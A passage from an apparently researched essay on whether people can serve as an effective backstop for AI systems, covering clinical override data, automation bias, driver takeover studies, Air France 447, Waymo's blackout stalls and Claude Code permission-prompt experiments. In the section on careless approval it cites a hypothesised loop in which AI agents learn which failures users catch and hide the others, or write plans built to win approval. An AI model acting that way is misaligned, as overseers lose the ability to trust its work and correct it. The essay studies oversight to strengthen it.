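The result looks different for a hospital that already has the AI, because using the physicians as a check on it would have replaced more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians' final answers corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers, so c is about 0.34. Their final answers were wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions the AI got right, so f is about 0.10. In 61 of those 67, the physician had kept a wrong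 first answer.

These are exam-style questions, and a physician who has already committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it than one who reads the AI's answer first. An f of 0.10 therefore can't be generalised to all hospitals, but it is still 50 times the 0.2% that made the radiologist's review worthwhile in the example above.

People also override correct verdicts when an AI is plainly better than they are. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were truthful with help from a model that was right 90% of the time. The participants were right 76% of the time, and would have been right about 89% of the time by accepting all of its verdicts.

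The forecasting evidence is weaker but more varied. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) asked 77 students and other adults to forecast real events, some with a language model and some without. She measured their error with a scaled Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 25.

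Ming then sorted the 42 people who had used AI by how they had used it. The 24 who mostly copied its answer scored 10.4. The nine who argued back and forth with it scored 3.8, better than the AI models' average of 5.5. The nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than answering 50% to everything. These results can't show that arguing with an AI makes anyone a better forecaster, because two of the groups had only nine people and Ming sorted people after the fact. They do suggest that an average can hide some people who improve the forecasts and others who make them much worse.

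| Trial | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and others | Median score on written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Accuracy on dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% (calculated) | 82.6% |
| Ming | Forecasting error, lower is better | 14.7 | 5.5 | 13.6 (calculated) |

The students in Ming's study were not expert forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems are now about level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. If the pattern in the 2024 review holds, superforecasters should have a better chance of improving an AI's forecasts than the students did.

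*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in which 103 clinical officers in Kenya treated 9,691 patients in 2025, about half of them with help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, and after adjustment the difference was not statistically significant. No patients were treated by the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the clinical officers made the AI safer.

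### Rare and severe failures

The trials mostly test for what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, on ordinary cases. A backstop can be useful without synergy, so the trials don't show that a hospital with a good enough AI should stop using a radiologist.

In the earlier example, reviewing every report from the improved AI, which has an error rate of 0.2%, lost $3 a report. Now suppose that one in fifty of its errors is severe and costs $500,000, while the rest still cost $1,000. That is one severe error in 25,000 reports. If the radiologist corrects half of the severe errors too, her review is worth about $7 a report. If she corrects only 5% of them, it loses $2 a report. She breaks even at about 15%.

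So the case for her review depends on whether she catches more than 15% of severe errors, and an ordinary trial would almost certainly fail to measure this. A trial with 736 separate cases, the number of decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study, would have a 97% chance of containing no severe failure.

A trial that scores one answer at a time can also underrate a person who notices patterns. Suppose a faulty update makes the AI miss the bleed in 50 scans, and the radiologist has a 10% chance of spotting the mistake in each one. If she corrects only the reports she spots, about 45 wrong reports go out. If the first mistake she spots makes her suspicious enough to have the system switched off, about nine do. This works only if she has a fresh chance of spotting the fault in each scan, because looking at 50 examples won't help if the fault produces a kind of error she can't see. She also has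 to suspect the system after a single mistake, even though a working AI makes mistakes too.

Some studies look at cases where the AI is likely to fail, with mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters checked whether sentences were true. They did significantly better than the AI on the sentences where it was less confident. This is good evidence that people can judge well in cases where an AI is weak. But an AI that reports low confidence has already done part of the backstop's job, and KataGo usually gave no such signal until it was too late.

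*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports less encouraging results for people who see the AI's answer. The study included 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, and the AI got 76 of them wrong. Showing people the AI's two best candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People who saw the AI's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

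An AI may also meet cases unlike its training data, as the scan reader did after the faulty update. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and others, who tested such cases on three difficult tasks and found that people and AI together did no better than the AI alone. That goes against the common hope that human flexibility will help on unfamiliar cases. However, the AI systems in that study are now at least five years old, and people could still catch a few disasters among unfamiliar cases without improving the average result.

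Whether adding a person appears to help can also depend on what is measured. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people corrected an AI that marks brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They typically didn't beat the AI at marking individual awakenings, but they often did better on the total counts that matter for a diagnosis.

Overall, the evidence is a good reason not to have a person review every output of an AI that is clearly better than she is, with the power to overrule it. There is too little evidence on severe and unfamiliar failures to settle the third premise. The 15% in the example may be easy or impossible for a real radiologist, and hospitals would have to measure it for their own systems.

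### Outages

The calculation is simpler when the AI is down. The radiologist has no correct AI reports to override, so f no longer matters, and the alternative to her work is a delay or no report at all, rather than the AI alone. Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of the cases that Wu and colleagues used, more than following the advice of any AI they tested (2.9% for the best system).

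The scores of people working alone are therefore the relevant ones for an outage. Goh's physicians scored 74% without GPT-4, and those in the dermatology study got 70.8% of questions right before they saw the AI's answer. Both figures are well below the AI's but far better than nothing. They probably overstate how well people would do in a real outage, because the researchers had planned for the AI's absence and no patients were queuing. They also come from people who had learned to practise before these tools existed.

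## Whether people notice that the AI has gone wrong

A server outage is obvious to everyone in a radiology department, but an AI that starts missing small bleeds can go unnoticed. The fourth premise is that people can notice such failures, take over in time and act freely. Most of the research on noticing comes from control rooms, cockpits and cars, and it is fairly discouraging.

### Bainbridge's ironies

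The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, starts with a plant designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks that are too hard to automate. They also have to watch the automatic system and step in when something abnormal happens.

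But the easy work that the engineer took away had helped the operators do the hard work. An operator who adjusts the plant by hand needs to know what it is doing to decide on his next adjustment, so he notices when a reading he relies on behaves oddly. (Bainbridge adds that he may be no better than anyone else at noticing changes in the readings he doesn't use.) Once the computer makes the adjustments, he no longer needs the readings and loses practice at the job. Bainbridge's paradox is that automation leaves the operator a task that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is running the plant.

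If an alarm does the monitoring, somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators pay little attention to equipment that has worked for years. One traditional remedy is to make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. If a tank has a slow leak, for example, a pump may work harder to keep it full, and the level looks normal until the pump can't keep up.

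She considered another irony more serious. The plant has a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet the operator is supposed to check those decisions. The computer uses more information than he can and works faster, so he can't verify each decision as it happens. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If his judgement wasn't good enough to run the plant, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to decide when the computer is wrong. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. An engineer can make it easier by having the computer use methods the operator can follow, at a pace he can keep up with, but those methods may not be the best available.

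Reviewers can catch some errors even when the AI is better than they are at the task, so "impossible" is too strong. A radiologist who is worse than the AI at finding small bleeds can still see that a report describes the wrong side of the head. Bainbridge's argument applies best to errors that only someone with better judgement than the reviewer would recognise, and these probably make up a growing share of the remaining errors as AI systems improve.

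### Vigilance and automation bias

Bainbridge took the idea that attention fades from studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. She cites Mackworth (1950) for the finding that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens there. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* adds that people supervising automation struggle to stay vigilant even for short periods, and that drivers' minds tend to wander when the driving is monotonous.

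The half-hour figure applies more to a technician who watches a screen all night in case the triage program fails than to a radiologist who reads one scan after another. The radiologist always has something to do, so her attention may last longer.

That problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. She may accept the AI's mark on a harmless shadow. She may also skip a part of the scan because the AI marked nothing there. This second mistake is probably harder to catch, since nothing on the screen draws her attention to it. Researchers have seen automation bias in many settings. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their satnavs into rivers and students who followed robots away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency.

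An AI system's good record can make the bias worse. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on AI systems that give direct answers instead of helping people think a question through. People came to rely more on these systems over time, and those who did were less able to detect even obvious errors when the systems later gave wrong guidance. This is a problem for a human backstop, who is supposed to catch the first serious failure after a long run of good results.

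Explanations from the AI may not help people much in noticing its errors. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, mainly when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and when people have a good reason to check. A radiologist who needs longer to study the AI's explanation than to read the scan will probably skip both and accept the AI's answer.

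### The drivers who watched themselves crash

A person who is made to pay attention may still not notice the failure. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested for Volvo Cars whether attentive drivers would notice, and Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the drivers' reactions in more detail.

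In the relevant experiments, 76 people each sat at the wheel of a Volvo on a test track near Gothenburg. The car appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. The researchers told participants beforehand that they had to supervise the car, that it might not handle objects in the lane, and that they could steer or brake at any time. Sixty participants received this information in classroom training and the other 16 in written instructions. Anyone who looked away too long or too often was reminded to watch the road.

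For half an hour the car followed another vehicle without trouble. Then that vehicle suddenly changed lanes, revealing either a rubbish bag or a stationary dummy car about 60 metres ahead. The participants had about three seconds to react, and their car neither braked nor warned them. Of the 76 participants, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

The short warning doesn't explain the crashes very well, because most drivers avoided the object and it had been visible for a few seconds earlier, before the vehicle in front hid it again. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, but drivers who had to keep them there crashed about as often as those who didn't. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They saw the object but didn't realise they had to do anything about it. A radiologist could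 fail in the same way if she saw a faint bleed, saw that the AI had reported none, and assumed that the AI had taken it into account.

Not all of these drivers had been attentive, however. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and Gustavsson found that drivers were more likely to crash if, during the uneventful half hour, they had looked at the road less, kept their gaze fixed on the centre of the road, or responded slowly to reminders. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of those who crashed had shown the first of these patterns. So the reminders got people to look at the road at the critical moment, but many had been supervising only partially until then.

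There are other reasons for caution. The drivers rated their trust in the car only after the event, when they knew whether they had crashed. They were also on a test track with two researchers in the car, and some may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. Still, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, which used a driving simulator, similarly concluded that drivers are generally unsuited to noticing a malfunction by comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing.

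### The arithmetic of rare errors

Even a reviewer who is good at spotting errors can raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports and 5 are wrong. A radiologist flags 80% of the wrong reports and 5% of the correct ones. She flags 4 wrong reports and about 50 correct ones, so only about 7% of the reports she flags are actually wrong.

In general, the share of her alarms that are right is

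p·c ÷ (p·c + (1 − p)·a)

where p is again the AI's error rate, c is now the share of errors she flags, and a is the share of correct reports she flags. If c and a stay the same, her alarms become less reliable as the AI improves.

| AI's error rate | Errors flagged per 10,000 reports | False alarms per 10,000 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 498 | 7% |
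| 0.05% | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |

A false alarm does less damage than a wrong override. If she asks a colleague to look again and he confirms the report, the hospital loses only a few minutes. But at an error rate of 0.5%, she has an even chance of raising nine alarms in a row without finding an error. She may then reasonably decide to speak up only when she is more certain.

Raising fewer alarms means she misses more errors, and a standard model from signal detection theory can estimate how many. In the model, each report looks suspicious to her to some degree, and she flags any report above a certain level. Wrong reports look more suspicious on average, but the levels of suspicion for right and wrong reports follow overlapping bell curves of the same width. If she raises her threshold until half of her alarms are right, she flags only about a third of the errors, down from 80%, even though she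 is as skilled and careful as before. This may partly explain why inspectors do worse when targets are rare.

Her doubtful alarms could still be useful if somebody counted them. Suppose a faulty update raises the number of wrong reports from 5 to 50 in every 1,000, the new errors look as suspicious as the old ones, and she flags suspicious reports as readily as before. Her alarms would rise from about 54 to 88 per 1,000 reports. She might not know which alarms were right, but the hospital would have a reason to check the system.

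### How people review AI agents

AI agents can give people many chances to catch errors by asking for permission before each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to do this by default. In August 2026 the company announced a new default, auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous ones) checks each step instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts.

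That figure alone doesn't prove that they were careless. Most commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. Testing whether people would catch a dangerous command requires showing them one.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect from approval fatigue. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't fall during a session.

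The testers also caught few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. The classifier let 116 through, and the testers stopped six of those, or about 5%, compared with the 13.6% they stopped overall. Six is a small number, but the result doesn't support the hope that people and the classifier would catch each other's mistakes.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it was arguing for its own product. The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. A developer who might delete her own company's database would perhaps read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But the experiment did measure whether people notice that the AI has gone wrong, which a backstop needs to do.

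Users pushed back more when they had something larger to consider. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference may come from developers rejecting sound plans because they preferred another approach. But the difference still suggests that people read plans, so what they do after approving one matters.

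Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise AI agents. Most had years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. The developers put a lot of effort into supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed files it must not delete, broke the work into small pieces and argued with the agent over the plan. They rarely watched it work. They checked the result afterwards, but often took shortcuts.

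Several developers judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming that it had done what the plan said. One said he just looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between. This fails when the agent departs from the plan, and the developers knew that agents sometimes forget an earlier decision or stray from the task. Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, though some pointed out that this evidence is only as good as the tests, which the agent may have written itself.

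The developers trusted AI most in the areas they knew least about. One said he usually had to trust the model when it used a programming library he had never used himself. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if their answers agreed, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

One developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly what his code did. Others found that reading the code was the hard part. There was a lot of it, it was unfamiliar because they hadn't written it, and whenever the agent fixed one thing they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues think people will always need some shortcuts, because agents produce more than anyone can fully check, and they don't regard using them as laziness. They think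 researchers should work out which shortcuts are safe.

The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. These developers also mostly gave their agents small tasks, and skipping live monitoring is less risky when an agent works for two minutes than when it works overnight.

### Could careless approval make AI harder to check?

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that careless approval might also affect how future systems behave. Companies commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge agents partly by how users respond to them. If a doubtful plan reads smoothly, a tired user approves it when an alert one would not. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then find less to question, approve faster and give worse feedback.

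This could happen without anyone at the company wanting it, whenever developers reward approval as a stand-in for correct work and the two differ. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related risk, that an agent might learn which failures its users tend to catch and hide the others.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and don't show it happening in any deployed agent, but they cite indirect evidence for some of its steps. In one study, people preferred and trusted flattering models over less flattering ones. In another, users gave good ratings to conversations with Claude that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. Both studies suggest that approval can be a poor guide to quality, but neither follows an agent through repeated rounds of training on careless approvals.

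The strength of the loop, if it exists, would depend on what developers do with the approvals. A company would weaken it by ignoring them or by checking a sample against what the agent had done. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly replace human feedback with feedback from AI systems, and they count this as a reason to doubt that people can correct the models. But it would also give a tired user's click less influence on training, which makes this loop less of a worry.

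### Will people adapt?

One reply is that people are still getting used to AI agents. They learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so perhaps they will learn how far to trust agents too, and it would be a mistake to design systems around the habits of beginners.

Mitchell and colleagues, who raise this objection themselves, give three answers. First, they argue that agents differ from those earlier tools. A search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and supervising it properly means keeping track of a long plan while the agent carries it out. Second, they note that many users already report trouble staying attentive, and that an experiment with brain recordings found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is weak support, because users would be expected to report such trouble in a technology's first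 years if they were still adapting to it, and writing an essay isn't supervising an agent. Third, they argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

The evidence from Claude Code suggests that people adapt, though often by checking less. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. But the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had learned to put their effort into limits and plans, which is sensible if they can't read everything.

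Airline pilots are the best precedent for the optimistic view. The Straits Times describes how the aviation industry learned, after some disasters, to teach pilots how each mode of their automation works and can fail, and to have them sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills. So people can get better at supervising machines, but in aviation this took decades and deliberate training.

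## Whether people can take over in time

A radiologist who notices that the AI has failed still has to do its work before a patient comes to harm. Even if she is skilled and willing, she may be too late, because part of the available time passes before she can do anything useful.

### The steps of a handover

Suppose the CT hospital's server crashes at two in the morning while a patient with a bleed is waiting for a result. The handover has five steps.

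1. Alert: the radiologist on call learns that the server is down.
2. Reorientation: she finds out which scans nobody has read and which patients can't wait.
3. Decision: she reads the scan and concludes that the patient needs surgery.
4. Action: she phones the surgeon.
5. Effect: the surgical team gets ready and starts operating.

It succeeds only if

alert + reorientation + decision + action + effect < T

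where T is the time between the failure and the moment when the harm becomes irreversible. Say the steps take 5, 10, 10, 5 and 25 minutes, and the operation must start within an hour. The total is 55 minutes, which is just short enough. If no alarm goes off and she hears about the crash after 15 minutes instead of 5, the total is 65 and she is too late, although she worked as fast as before. When the AI fails silently, the first step alone can take weeks.

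Some systems, unlike an airliner in mid-flight, can give people more time to take over by stopping. They have a safe stopping state, a condition that they can reach by themselves and in which they do no serious harm while they wait for a person. For example, a program that drafts letters can stop drafting until office staff are available to sort out the problem.

A system can also check whether a handover is feasible before it attempts one. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* describes a self-driving car that estimates the time left as

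(distance to the hazard − minimum safe distance) ÷ speed

At 70 mph, with a hazard 200 metres ahead and a safe distance of 30 metres, the driver has about 5.4 seconds to take over. If the driver would need longer than that to react, take the controls and steady the car, it brakes or steers by itself while warning the driver.

### How long drivers take

Most measurements of how quickly people take over come from cars that drive themselves until they meet something they can't handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. It collected 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

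Drivers holding a device such as a phone took about 1.3 seconds longer to take over. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. This is discouraging for a human backstop, who may go years before having to take over at all.

Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time to do it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take the wheel. The longest average takeover time came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. So a quick takeover may only mean that the situation was urgent.

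Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent handovers. They asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control in normal motorway traffic at 70 mph, after either monitoring the car or reading a newspaper. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car at that speed covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. Drivers who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more.

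If a car maker gave drivers only the average time needed to take over, slower drivers would not have enough. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers needing far longer than the mean. Zhang and colleagues point out that the published averages also leave out people who never reacted, so drivers look somewhat better at taking over than they are. But Liang and colleagues warn against asking drivers to take over much too early, since they may think the request is a false alarm. The studies they compared recommended giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds.

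Cars on sale may give drivers much less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two cars as they drifted out of their lane. The warnings came about half a second before the car crossed the line, less than the fastest group average in Zhang and colleagues' collection. A driver who relied on the warning would have had almost no chance of taking over in time.

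### Having the controls without understanding the situation

In many of these studies, timing stops when the driver turns the wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane. She would then still lack situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow.

Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers given seven seconds' warning, a common warning time in experiments, had low situation awareness. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* mentions a study in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision. Under time pressure, people often act before they have reoriented themselves. Eriksson told the University of Southampton that too little warning in ordinary traffic could make drivers swerve or brake harshly, which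 endangers everyone around them.

### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, records what followed second by second.

The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected at 2:10:05. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the findings quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), and the speed readings no longer agreed. The pilot flying immediately said, "I have the controls." The aircraft was rolling to the right, and as he corrected the roll he also pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said, "we've lost the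 speeds". He was told several times to descend and lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

After 46 seconds the stall warning began to sound continuously. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot kept pulling it up. The warning lasted 54 seconds, and neither man mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

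The captain came back 97 seconds after the disconnection. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and he needed a handover himself from two colleagues, who told him they had no valid displays. The warning had just stopped because the speed readings had become invalid again. When the pilot lowered the nose for a while, the readings returned and the warning started again. Anyone judging by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake. The recording ended four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

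A pilot had the controls within seconds, which is an excellent takeover by the usual measure, but the crew failed to reorient themselves. About a minute after the disconnection, all three speed displays agreed again for roughly half a minute, yet the pilot kept pulling the nose up. The crew probably also had to start recovering well before the impact, because an aircraft needs height to recover from a stall.

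The ice had caused a common-cause failure, disconnecting the autopilot and removing the readings the pilots needed to fly in its place. They therefore had to take over just when the aircraft was hardest to understand. The same thing could happen in the CT hospital if the crash that stops the AI also locks the radiologist out of the patients' records.

One accident can't show how often sudden handovers fail, and another crew might have recovered. But inexperience doesn't obviously explain this failure. The captain had almost 11,000 flying hours, and all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–09 training season. Unlike a confused driver, who can pull over, they couldn't stop to think.

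### The San Francisco blackout

Stopping didn't solve the problem for Waymo's self-driving taxis on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the area. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the outage began at 1.09 p.m. and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak two hours later.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker gives advice and doesn't drive the car. The car stays where it is until the answer comes, which is usually soon.

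The cars could do the task. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026), a filing to the state's utilities regulator, adds that they had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., however, confirmation requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

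Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to fetch it after the rest. Waymo points out that the stops weren't all at dark signals. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to have counted stops as cars when it wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

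*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. City records list 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One Waymo car was in the way when firefighters arrived at the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Another held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and the dispatcher who phoned Waymo about it was still on hold ten minutes later.

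In all, dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's emergency operators received about 40% more calls than usual that day. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers to the hotline, according to the SFCTA. The same surge therefore left a street blocked and made it harder for the city to reach the company about it.

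Both sides were arguing before a regulator, so neither account is an independent finding. SFMTA admits that the city can't easily separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the blackout, and it thinks busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars, which would be the most useful figure to know.

Axios reported at the time that outside experts first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo later described the volume of requests as the main cause. That fits the view of Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. An earlier, smaller warning came on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline during another emergency without getting effective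 help.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it first deployed the cars, and is now adapting them to its current scale. The requests were sensible for a small fleet, because if one car is unsure about a broken traffic light, a person can look at the picture and answer. But on the evening of 20 December, hundreds of cars encountered broken traffic lights.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane has reached a safe stopping state. The answer may depend on what other cars are doing. Drivers can go round one stationary taxi, but Mission Local (2025) reported as many as five stalled together, and Smith notes that some robotaxis blocked others. Remote workers might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if they handle each request separately.

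Tesla's taxis were unaffected, according to Elon Musk. They had human drivers on board, and each driver was responsible for only one car, so no queue could form. A company that wants to run taxis without drivers can't do this, so its cars have to share their human backstop.

### Why the queue grows so fast

A shared backstop can fall behind quickly. In a hypothetical example, twenty remote operators each clear one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour between them. Normally 300 requests arrive an hour, so the operators are idle three quarters of the time. If a power cut raises that to 2,400 an hour, requests arrive twice as fast as the operators can clear them.

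Each hour the operators now fall another 1,200 requests behind. After 30 minutes 600 requests are waiting, and at 20 a minute the operators need 30 minutes to get through them, so a car that sends a request at that moment waits about half an hour. In general, if the surge has lasted for a time t, a new request waits for

t × (requests per hour ÷ capacity per hour − 1)

| Requests per hour | Waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request | Time to clear the queue if requests then drop to 300 an hour |
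|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | none | none |
| 1,200 | 0 | none | none |
| 1,500 | 150 | 7.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2,400 | 600 | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 4,800 | 1,800 | 90 minutes | 2 hours |

The table assumes that requests arrive evenly, and it leaves out requests created when waiting cars block other cars. Real requests come in bunches, so short queues would form before demand reached 1,200 an hour. Even without these effects, at 2,400 requests an hour or more, the operators need longer to clear the queue than the surge took to create it. A queue can therefore last long after the surge ends, and in San Francisco reports of incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

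A backstop sized for average demand fails when a shared cause, such as a blackout, makes many systems need help at once. Before the blackout, this team would have looked too large. A manager who wrongly assumed that the cars needed help independently of each other would have expected requests, which averaged 300 an hour, to hardly ever exceed about 350, and might reasonably have cut the team by half.

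The company could handle the surge by employing 40 operators, but they would be idle seven eighths of the time in a normal week. It could instead have the cars send fewer requests, as Waymo chose to do. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals sets off an alert. If such a change cut the 2,400 requests to 600, the original 20 operators could easily handle them. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor, argues that regulators need rules for how companies use remote assistance.

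But fewer requests also mean fewer human checks when the streets are most chaotic. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage dark signals without those checks. They are weaker evidence of how the cars would manage in an earthquake, which might raise questions that Waymo hasn't prepared for and also damage the mobile network.

Radiology could have the same problem if hospitals shared their backstop to save money. Suppose ten hospitals use the same AI and pay one radiologist to be on call for all of them at night. Each hospital produces six head scans an hour, and she can read ten. If one hospital's server crashes, she can keep up. If the supplier's system fails at all ten, she gets 60 scans an hour, and after the first hour 50 are waiting. The next patient's scan would wait five hours, and the patient with the bleed had only one. She could read the urgent scans first if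 she knew which they were, but the hospitals were using the AI to sort them.

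## Authority, incentives and blame

A person may notice an AI system's mistake in good time and still let it stand, because her employer would ignore the objection or because objecting would count against her. So the fourth premise also requires that she is free to act. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively if and only if she has all of the following:

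- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough to recognise the risk and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly.

Competence isn't on the list, because Sterz and colleagues see it as something that helps a person meet these conditions.

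### A claims reviewer with a quota

In a hypothetical case, a doctor reviews claims for a health insurer. An AI recommends which treatments the insurer should refuse to pay for, and no refusal goes out until she signs it. She has to finish 120 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes.

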